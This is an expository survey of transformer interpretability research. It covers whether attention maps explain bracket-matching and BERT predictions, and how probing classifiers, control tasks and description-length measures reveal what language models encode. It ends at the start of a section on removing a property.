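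A programmer would solve the task with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. Earlier research had found attention heads that seemed to do the same by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. One would hope to see this pattern in an attention map, and Wen and colleagues asked whether a model needs it to solve the task.

They first analysed a two-layer transformer whose first layer has already worked out the type and depth of every bracket and passes on nothing else. (The depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.) Let s(q, x) be the score that a closing bracket q gives to an earlier bracket x in the second layer. The balance condition is that for every matching pair, consisting of an opening bracket o and a closing bracket c,

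s(q, o) − s(q, c) is the same for every q

Softmax turns a fixed difference between scores into a fixed ratio between weights, so if c receives twice as much weight as o from one closing bracket, it receives twice as much from all of them. The value vector of c can then be half as long as that of o and point the opposite way, so that the two weighted vectors always cancel out.

To see why a perfect model must satisfy this condition, take a sequence that ends in a closing bracket but still has an unmatched opening bracket, and insert the same matched pair into it many times. The correct continuation doesn't change. In the attention layer, however, each pair adds some vector u to the total v from the original sequence. After β insertions the total is v + βu, which the layer rescales to a fixed length:

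(v + βu) / ‖v + βu‖

If u is not zero, this vector approaches u / ‖u‖ as β grows, and the information in v disappears. For example, suppose an unmatched "(" contributes (1, 0), an unmatched "[" contributes (0, 1) and each inserted pair leaves a residue of (0.1, 0.1). After 1,000 pairs, the totals are (101, 100) and (100, 101). Rescaled to length 1, these are (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711), so the model can barely distinguish which bracket it has to close. Adding more pairs makes the two vectors arbitrarily close. A model that is right at every length must therefore have u = 0, which implies the balance condition if every bracket contributes something to the total.

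Wen and colleagues also prove the converse, that a balanced model can solve the task if its first layer represents the brackets suitably and its last feed-forward block is large enough. This half of the theorem is more fragile because it relies on rescaling the attention output before adding the residual connection. If the layer rescales afterwards, the result fails for texts of unlimited length.

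### Solving the task with equal attention

The balance condition places few constraints on the attention map. Equal weights satisfy it because every difference between the scores is then zero. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer that attends equally to every available token can generate the bracket language at any length.

For example, the sequence "( [ ]" has four tokens once a special start token is added, so each gets a weight of 0.25. The second layer has a separate direction for each combination of bracket type and nesting level, and the two brackets of a pair have opposite values.

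| Token | Weight | Round bracket, level 1 | Square bracket, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| [ | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| ] | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Output | | 0.25 | 0 |

The square brackets cancel and only "(" is left, so the model can determine that the next closing bracket has to be round. If several brackets are still open, the feed-forward block uses their levels to identify the innermost one.

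Equal attention in the first layer is also enough to find the depth. Suppose opening brackets have a value of 1, closing brackets −1 and the start token 0. For the sequence "( [ ]", the average over the four tokens, including the start token, is (1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 1/4. The start token also supplies a second number, one divided by the sequence length, which here is 1/4. Dividing the average by this number gives the correct depth of 1.

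In this model, the value vectors and feed-forward blocks do all the bracket matching. An attention map would correctly show that the model doesn't select particular tokens, but nobody could tell from the map that it was matching brackets. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed in this way, and their accuracy was above 99%.

### Which patterns does training produce?

To test whether training produces the other solutions that had been proved to exist, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. The sequences had two bracket types and a depth of at most 4. All the models identified at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their second-layer attention maps did not look like a stack. The maps also changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and even the random starting values.

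The researchers trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the resulting maps for the same 16-bracket sequence. They measured the variation between two maps by summing the squared differences between their weights.

| Setup | Average variation |
|---|---|
| With position encoding | 2.20 |
| Without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
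| Random maps | 2.85 |

The ordinary models differ from one another almost as much as random maps do. Maps can differ even more than this, because random rows spread their weight over many tokens and so differ only moderately. Two rows that put all their weight on different tokens have a variation of 2. On incomplete bracket sequences, ordinary models averaged 11.92 with position encoding and 14.51 without it, because some models attended mostly to the current position and others to the first.

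The low variation in the restricted setup shows that non-uniqueness is a matter of degree. When the researchers fixed the second layer's input, training produced similar attention maps nearly every time, at least with the encoding of type and depth used for this measurement. Some other encodings and learning rates produced visibly different maps.

Variation also depends on the layer. In a further experiment, with a slightly different architecture and 19-bracket sequences, random maps had a variation of 3.33.

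| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.05 | 7.72 | – |
| Three layers | 0.07 | 5.07 | 24.06 |

The first layers were nearly identical across models, with attention close to uniform. We would expect this if these layers count brackets to find the depth, although Wen and colleagues did not test whether they do.

The models also behaved less alike than their accuracy suggests. Many did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets than on short ones, so they had not learned a rule that works at any length. Among models with the restricted first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse on long sequences. Wen and colleagues penalised models during training for changing a prediction when matched pairs were added before the sequence. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long sequences. When they repeated the test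 on incomplete sequences, the correlation did not appear, but the penalty still helped. Calculating how far a model is from balance requires the value vectors as well as the attention scores, so an attention map alone would not have been enough to predict these differences.

An attention map can also look meaningful but be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy a bracket sequence. In a one-layer model with over 90% accuracy, the head attended to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The model could copy each token through the residual connection without using attention.

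### Single weight matrices

Attention maps change with every text, but researchers can instead examine the matrices of learned numbers that produce them. Wen and colleagues prove that examining only one such matrix can also mislead. They consider a large transformer with random weights, which can be pruned by setting individual weights to zero. If it is wide enough and has four times as many layers as any given smaller transformer, then with high probability some pruning of it closely approximates the smaller one.

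The large network has more layers than it needs, and pruning can make the spare layers, which can be anywhere in the network, pass their input on almost unchanged. We can therefore choose any one matrix and prune the network in two ways, so that the two pruned networks share that matrix but approximate transformers with entirely different functions. Someone who saw only that matrix could not tell which function the pruned network computes.

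The theorem shows what is possible in a pruned random network, but not that trained models often share matrices in this way. It also doesn't apply to someone who examines all the matrices together, because the two networks differ elsewhere. Wen and colleagues say their results leave room for circuit analysis, which traces how several components of a particular model work together.

### Replacing attention with a constant average

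The bracket models are tiny, and natural language might leave less freedom. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested how far BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, depend on computing new attention weights for every text. For each head, they averaged the attention maps over a set of texts and used the average for all inputs:

C = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

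The heads still moved information between positions, and the value vectors still depended on the text, but the attention weights no longer depended on it. The researchers kept the rest of the model fixed and trained a small classifier on its hidden states for each of six tasks.

Replacing every head lowered scores by 8% on average. Replacing half of the heads usually made little difference and sometimes improved the score. The table gives results for the base version of RoBERTa. The last column is for heads with all weights set to zero, which removes attention.

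| Task | Normal attention | Constant average | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

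Hassid and colleagues report a largest drop of 20%, but the CoLA score in this table falls by about a third. The 8% average drop also understates the importance of attention, because several of these tasks need little of it. On MNLI, normal attention adds 0.12 to the score and constant attention adds 0.03, so three quarters of the benefit comes from weights that depend on the text. For recognising names, constant attention provides over 90% of the benefit.

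About 90% of RoBERTa's average attention maps had a diagonal pattern like those in BERT. A constant map can reproduce this pattern, which partly explains the small losses in performance. Models that performed better with normal attention also lost more performance without it, so adapting the weights to the text may be part of why they perform better.

Performance fell more on predicting masked words, the task on which these models were originally trained. The logarithm of perplexity rose from about 2 to between 3 and 3.5. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the models are so specialised in this task that any change to their structure makes them worse at it. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, a similar model trained on a different task, whose figure rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA's figure was already 3.51 before the change, so it had less room to worsen.

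If a constant average can replace a head's attention map with little effect on the scores, the map is a poor candidate for explaining a prediction, as are the maps of the heads that Kovaleva and colleagues disabled. However, the scores are totals over many texts, so some individual predictions may have become correct while others became wrong.

### When the weights have to respond to the text

More recent work on GPT-style models suggests that constant attention is enough for some heads and some tasks. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) took the quarter of heads whose attention weights varied least between texts and replaced those weights with constant averages halfway through training, then let the rest of the model adapt. Perplexity rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Choosing heads at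 random from the same layers nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model, and replacing half of the heads raised perplexity more than replacing a quarter.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which a fixed table of random numbers, some of them negative, replaced the attention weights from the start. In a second design, they froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values, but the weights still depended on the text.

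| Task | Normal | Random queries and keys | Random constant table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

The random table works as well as normal attention on the parentheses task, a simpler version of Wen and colleagues' task with only one bracket type. It fails at retrieval, where the model sees up to 30 pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of one pair, and has to give the second. The position of the right pair varies, so the model has to move information from a position that depends on the text, which a constant table can't do. Dong and colleagues found that models with random queries and keys do learn heads that look up earlier occurrences of a symbol. Attention maps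 have a better chance of showing something about how the model works in a task like this, because the model cannot succeed with weights that ignore the text.

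## What did probing show that language models encode?

An attention weight shows where a head gets information from, but not what the information is. To find that out, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties such as part of speech from the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Doubts about attention were one motive for this work. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites Jain and Wallace as a reason to examine hidden states instead of attention weights. The research, most of it on BERT, found a good deal of grammar in the hidden states, but there is much weaker support for the popular claim that BERT works out grammar first and meaning later.

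### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether layer 6 of BERT encodes the tense of verbs.

1. Freeze the model, so that training the probe can't change it.
2. Run the model on sentences in which linguists have labelled the tense of each verb, and save each verb's hidden state at layer 6.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state alone.
4. Test the classifier on verbs in new sentences.

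The simplest probe is linear. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use one that needs no gradual training, because a formula gives the best weights directly. If the rows of X are the hidden states, and each row of Y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other label, the weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where λ is a small number that discourages extreme weights. For a new hidden state h, the probe calculates hW, which gives one score per label, and chooses the label with the highest score. For example, take a hidden state of (2, 1) and weights of (0.5, −0.2) for "past" and (−0.1, 0.6) for "present". The scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the probe answers "past".

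A linear probe can only weight and add the entries of a vector, so if it succeeds, the model has already encoded the property in a simple form. A larger probe might compute the property itself. Even a linear probe can succeed by memorising that "walked" is past and "walks" is present. To detect this, researchers train the same probe on a control task, in which every word form has a random label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

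### Recovering parse trees

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the hidden states contain a sentence's whole dependency tree. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "She bought a car", "She" and "a" are three links apart, because the path runs through "bought" and "car". Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that makes squared distances between hidden states match distances in the tree:

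d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts only B, and the same B has to work for every sentence.

Squared distances can match a tree exactly if each link has its own direction. Suppose B turns the hidden state of "bought" into (0, 0, 0), "She" into (1, 0, 0), "car" into (0, 1, 0) and "a" into (0, 1, 1). The squared distance between "She" and "a" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links between them in the tree, and the other pairs also match the tree. The squared length of each vector gives the word's depth in the tree, from 0 for "bought" to 2 for "a". Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict depth this way.

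On new sentences, they linked all the words into the tree with the smallest total distance and compared it with the annotated tree, ignoring link direction. They also checked whether the depth probe gave the lowest depth to the root, the sentence's main word. The table includes ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
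|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The most useful comparison is with the untrained layer, which mixes information between words but has learned nothing about language. The probe still recovers almost 60% of the links from it, and 17 points more from ELMo's trained layer of the same size. The trees also take up few of the available dimensions. When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that B could keep, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128, whereas BERT's hidden states have 768 or 1,024.

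The score of 82.5 also depends on the probe. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a more conventional parser that has the same number of parameters. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, and 11.1 points more in English. Hewitt and Manning expected this, since they wanted to test a strict hypothesis about the geometry of the hidden states. A lower score on their probe therefore doesn't mean that a model encodes less syntax. (Clark and colleagues' classifier scored 77 from attention maps, but on a stricter measure that requires the right direction for each link.)

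### Word order and sentence structure

A probe, like an attention head, can often find a grammatical role from position alone. In most short sentences, for example, the first auxiliary verb is also the auxiliary of the main clause. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) used this overlap to test whether position or grammatical role is easier to extract from BERT. They trained probes to find the main auxiliary using only sentences where it comes first, like "the cat will eat the fish that can swim", then tested them on sentences like "the cat that can meow will sleep". A probe that had learned to pick the first auxiliary would choose "can" instead of "will".

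The probe receives one token's hidden state at a time, so it can't analyse the sentence. With BERT base it was almost always right from layers 4 to 11, and with BERT large it was right over 85% of the time after layer 5. When it was wrong, it nearly always chose the first auxiliary.

A similar test for subjects gave mixed results. Lin and colleagues trained the probes on sentences like "the bee can sting", where the subject is the first noun. On "the queen bee can sting", BERT base did almost perfectly in its later layers, but BERT large did worse than chance, which they could not explain. Both did badly on "the queen's bee can sting". They suspect that BERT confuses the possessive "'s" with a shortened "is", which would make "queen" look like a subject. If so, BERT relies partly on local cues and doesn't build one consistent analysis of the sentence.

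Lin and colleagues trained probes to find the nth token of a sentence, for n from 2 to 9. In BERT base, accuracy was almost perfect in layers 1 to 3 and dropped sharply from layer 4 on, especially for later positions. They conclude that BERT gradually replaces positional information with hierarchical information.

Some positional information remains. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained probes to estimate the number of words in a sentence from the average of its hidden states. Accuracy fell from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.44 in the last. In the upper layers, most of the remaining information came from the separator and the full stop, whose hidden states still varied with their position, so a probe that uses only ordinary words would miss it.

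### Does BERT process grammar before meaning?

Older language software often ran as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and matched different mentions of the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the same order in BERT's layers. They used eight labelling tasks and gave each probe only the hidden states of the words it had to label.

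They measured the role of each layer in two ways. One was to give the probe a weighted sum of all the layers and let it learn the weights, on the assumption that more useful layers get larger weights. The other was to train a series of probes. The first had only BERT's input vectors, and each later one could draw on one more layer. If Δₗ is the improvement in F1 from adding layer l, the expected layer for a task is

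Σ l Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

Tenney and colleagues report that, from earlier to later layers, BERT large encodes parts of speech, then phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over most of the network. Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes for the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, which is correct because Toronto is a sports team here, only after the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing that someone "smoked". Tenney and colleagues describe the work as exploratory.

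Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, reanalysed these results and found that the expected layer follows the pipeline order closely, with a correlation of 0.93. But the average layer according to the learned weights has a correlation of only 0.32 with that order, which is not statistically significant with eight tasks.

Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers. Suppose a probe improves by 10 points at layer 1, 5 points at layer 2 and 5 points at layer 20. The expected layer is (10 + 10 + 100) / 20 = 6, although layer 6 contributed nothing. In Tenney and colleagues' data, all eight tasks improved most at one of the first four layers, six of them at the first. Semantic tasks have a higher average because they continue to improve slightly in later layers. Niu and colleagues argue that the data would look the same if BERT handled syntax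 and meaning in parallel, with meaning spread more evenly across layers.

They then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each layer and each token, separately for every sentence. They ran it on ten tasks from 20 random starting points and saved the results after each of 30 rounds of training. The tasks covered surface properties such as sentence length, syntactic properties such as tree depth, and semantic properties such as tense. Kendall's τ between the pipeline order and the layer with the most weight was 0.503 for all ten tasks, but only 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layer with the most weight also varied with the sentence and the random starting point. The token with the most weight was more stable; for tense, for example, it was usually the verb or its ending.

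These results also have weaknesses. The task set counts tense and the number of the subject as semantic, though Niu and colleagues agree that both are arguably grammatical. This makes syntax and semantics harder to tell apart, regardless of how BERT encodes them. GridLoc also uses the probe's own attention weights to measure importance, the practice Jain and Wallace criticised.

Another objection is that the tasks involve different amounts of text. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced Tenney and colleagues' results for seven tasks, then grouped the examples by how many tokens the labelled words spanned. Several tasks had a higher expected layer when the spans were longer. At any given length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than names, but dependencies spanning at least nine tokens had a higher expected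 layer than names spanning three to five.

Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks by changing the mix of lengths. The order isn't fixed, but the data still exclude most rankings. BERT does tend to make simple, local properties available earlier than complex ones, but the evidence doesn't show that it works through the stages of a pipeline.

### BERT models that answer questions

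The studies described so far used pretrained BERT without fine-tuning. Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer questions about a text, and trained probes on every layer before and after fine-tuning. Some probes labelled names, coreference and relations between entities. Others identified the type of question or the sentences needed to answer it. The probes were small two-layer networks, which can extract information that a linear probe can't.

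They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and saw four phases across the layers. The early layers grouped words by topic, and the middle layers grouped entities with their attributes. Later layers brought the question close to the relevant sentence. The last layers separated the answer from everything else, as with "detention" for the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?"

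The probes partly support this account. They detected names in earlier layers than coreference or relations, and on two of the three datasets they identified the relevant sentences best in the higher layers. On the third, HotpotQA, the probes were poor at finding the relevant sentences, and BERT itself scored below an older baseline when the text contained distracting sentences. But the phases are mainly an interpretation of plots, and a reader who knows the answer can easily see a pattern in them.

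Fine-tuning hardly changed how well the probes could label names, coreference and relations. But the probes got better at labeling question types from layer 5 on in the model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and worse in the model fine-tuned on bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles in which the type of question matters little.

In 2019, van Aken and colleagues also plotted GPT-2's hidden states, without training probes on them. In most layers the first token was so far from the others that they had to leave it out. This was four years before Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks. The extreme vector that GPT-2 builds at the first position probably explains the distance.

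### Do the findings hold for later models?

*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 160 studies published up to October 2024 that looked inside models without fine-tuning them. Of these, 122 examined BERT or its single-language versions, 13 examined GPT-2 and none examined Llama. The review concludes that these models represent syntax well overall. Most studies find it mainly in the middle layers, but some place it lower or higher, and the location can vary with the language and the training task.

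Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) compared far more models in *Holmes*, a benchmark that combines 208 datasets. They trained linear probes on the last layer of 59 models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The probes did better on word forms and syntax than on meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. Scores on such different datasets aren't strictly comparable, so part of the gap may come from harder tasks. Probes generally scored higher on larger models. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, on average raised scores for word forms and syntax but slightly lowered them for meaning.

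Among models with up to 220 million parameters, BERT-style models did surprisingly well, winning 52% of their comparisons with other models, while GPT-style models won 21%. Even the largest Llama 2 did not match BERT at identifying the parts of speech of the 20 most common words. Waldis and colleagues suggest that this is because a GPT-style model can't use the words that follow the one it is processing.

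Probing the last layer may also put GPT-style models at a disadvantage. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tests probes on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 24 text-classification tasks. Intermediate layers gave better results than the last one in every model, and the paper recommends probing at about 60% of the model's depth. This suggests that *Holmes* underestimates what these models encode, although the tasks don't test grammar.

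Li and Subramani probed every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In English, a linear probe identified inflection, such as past tense or plural, with about 90% to 100% accuracy in every layer. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6, so memorising words doesn't explain the result. Accuracy at identifying a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", started at 80% to 100% and declined in later layers. Selectivity for base forms was close to zero, so the probes probably recognised individual words rather than anything that "walk" and "walked" share.

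They also found that, in the middle layers, probes for the base form were 60% to 90% accurate on the hidden states but only 20% to 40% accurate on the outputs of the attention heads. The residual connection carries much of this information forward, so someone who studied only what attention adds would miss it.

Newer models don't all encode grammar and meaning in the same order across their layers either. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) measures how similar the hidden states are for sentences with the same structure or the same meaning, without training probes. In DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2 and Gemma 3, both kinds of similarity were highest in the inner layers, but similarity for meaning peaked much earlier in Gemma 3 than in the other two.

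### Which properties, layers and models

The table lists the findings with the most direct support. "Best layers" means the layers where probes did best. Other layers may contain the same information in a form that is harder to extract.

| Property | Best layers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a word | 1 to 3 of 12 | BERT base |
| Auxiliary of the main clause | 4 to 11 of 12 | BERT base |
| Links in the dependency tree (about 80%) | Around 7 of 12 or 15 of 24 | BERT base and large |
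| Semantic relations between words | No clear location | BERT base and large |
| Inflection in English | All | 19 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B |
| Identity of a word in English | Early | The same 19 models |

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax, and BERT and its variants still accounted for 58% of the results. They also found that probing has become less popular, with the number of probing studies on BERT-style models falling from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. They think this may be because researchers have become more aware of the method's limits, above all that finding a property in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it.

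## Does a model use what a probe can find?

A probe might identify the part of speech of 97% of words from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't rely on parts of speech. The probe may have learned the task itself, for example by memorising which words are nouns. Or the hidden states may encode parts of speech, but the model's output may not depend on that information. Researchers have fairly good ways to check whether the probe learned the task itself. It is much harder to show that a model uses what a probe finds, and several studies from 2026 describe models that encode a property, or even the correct answer, with little sign of it in their output.

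### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed the control tasks that Li and Subramani later used. The control task for parts of speech gave each word form one of 45 tags at random, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition and "the" always as an adverb.

Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model. The linear probe was 97.2% accurate at part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% accurate at a control task, in which each distinct word is assigned a random tag. Its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, is therefore 26.0 percentage points.

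| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, hardly helped. In tests on finding each word's grammatical parent, a network with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control task than on the real one.

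Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

Memorised words can also mislead researchers who study attention heads. A head may link "members" to "introduced" because the two words often occur together, whether or not one is the subject of the other. In *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) built some sentences with ungrammatical word forms, such as "members introduction", and others where the labels paired unrelated words. They lowered the rank of any head that also did well on these. Four methods of ranking BERT's heads had agreed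 poorly, with rank correlations below 0.38, and the controls raised these by at least 0.1. The heads ranked highest after the controls were also about 9 percentage points better at finding grammatical pairs that rarely occur together than those ranked highest before.

Selectivity can be low because of the hidden states rather than the probe. A random tag depends only on the word, so hidden states that make words easy to recognise also make the control task easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that queries the model through prompts. This probe assigned 74.48% of random tags correctly and had the lowest selectivity in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated that it learned the least by itself.

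Researchers still use control tasks, but they have to fit them to whatever a probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will let a model recover the right answer when copied into another run. A probe could do well just by recognising how early in the chain a state comes from, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. The average margin in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

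### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states of a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. For all the tags y and hidden states x, the cost is

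L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the total must also account for the probe. Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. One adds the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights, which is larger for a complicated probe. In the other, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, and she and Bob both train the same probe on them, so she doesn't need to send its weights. She uses the probe to compress the next 0.1%, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the tags. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, most of the tags take very few bits to send.

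The two methods gave similar results for ELMo. The table shows results from the method that sends the probe's weights, with lengths in kilobits. Sending the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
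| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needs a much longer description for the random tags. When Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion in eight, while description length never did.

Layer 1 scores better on description length, while layer 2 scores better on selectivity. Description length measures how easily a probe can learn the real tags from a layer, and selectivity measures how much harder random tags are to learn.

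It also gives a clearer comparison with untrained networks. For labels of grammatical relations, the description took 158 kilobits with context-free word vectors, 103 with a randomly initialised layer on top of them and 80 with the trained layer. The random layer therefore achieves 55 kilobits of the trained layer's 78-kilobit saving. As with the parse trees that Hewitt and Manning recovered, much of what the probe finds comes from mixing the word vectors together.

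### The information was already in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of asking how much information about grammar a hidden state contains. In information theory, the information that hidden states R give about tags T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tags in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, and no computation can add information about the tags that the sentence didn't have. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which is almost certain, the sentence can in principle also be recovered from them, so nothing is lost either:

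I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does. The same would be true of an encrypted copy of the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the hidden states encode the structure or the probe learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy and recommend always using the most accurate probe. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

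They then estimated how much BERT adds to fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Multilingual BERT provided more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It provided more about grammatical relations in all eleven, with the largest gain, 12%, in English. That percentage understates BERT's contribution because it is a share of the total uncertainty about the English labels, which is 4.48 bits. FastText leaves 1.00 bit of that uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what remains after fastText.

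In the other six languages, BERT appeared to provide less information about parts of speech than fastText. This is impossible in theory, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. The estimated differences were negative because real probes have limited training data and can't extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that researchers study how easy the information is to extract.

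Description length is one way to measure how easily a probe can extract information. A probe trained on encrypted sentences would need an enormous number of examples, even though the sentences still contain all the information. The objection doesn't invalidate probing, but it changes what a good result means. A probe can show that BERT has made syntax easier to extract than it is from the words, but the mere presence of syntax in BERT's hidden states is trivial.

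### Properties that a task doesn't need

Even information that is easy to extract may have no effect on a model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help these models choose an answer, because it never varied. The researchers also trained models on the same number of ordinary pairs, in which tense varied, and probed both sets of models for tense.

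For a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, the probe detected tense with 82.9% accuracy when tense had varied in the network's training data and 82.8% when it hadn't, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Memorising words can't explain these results, because the probes' training and test sentences used different verbs and nouns for the property in question.

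Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again whether or not tense had varied. In another experiment, a network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter had no bearing on the task. The probe did less well on smaller networks, which have less room for irrelevant information.

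These were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers, but a similar problem can arise with BERT after fine-tuning. Tense often helps predict a missing word, so pretraining encourages BERT to encode it. A probe may still find tense after the model has been fine-tuned to classify film reviews, even if that task doesn't need it.

### Removing a property

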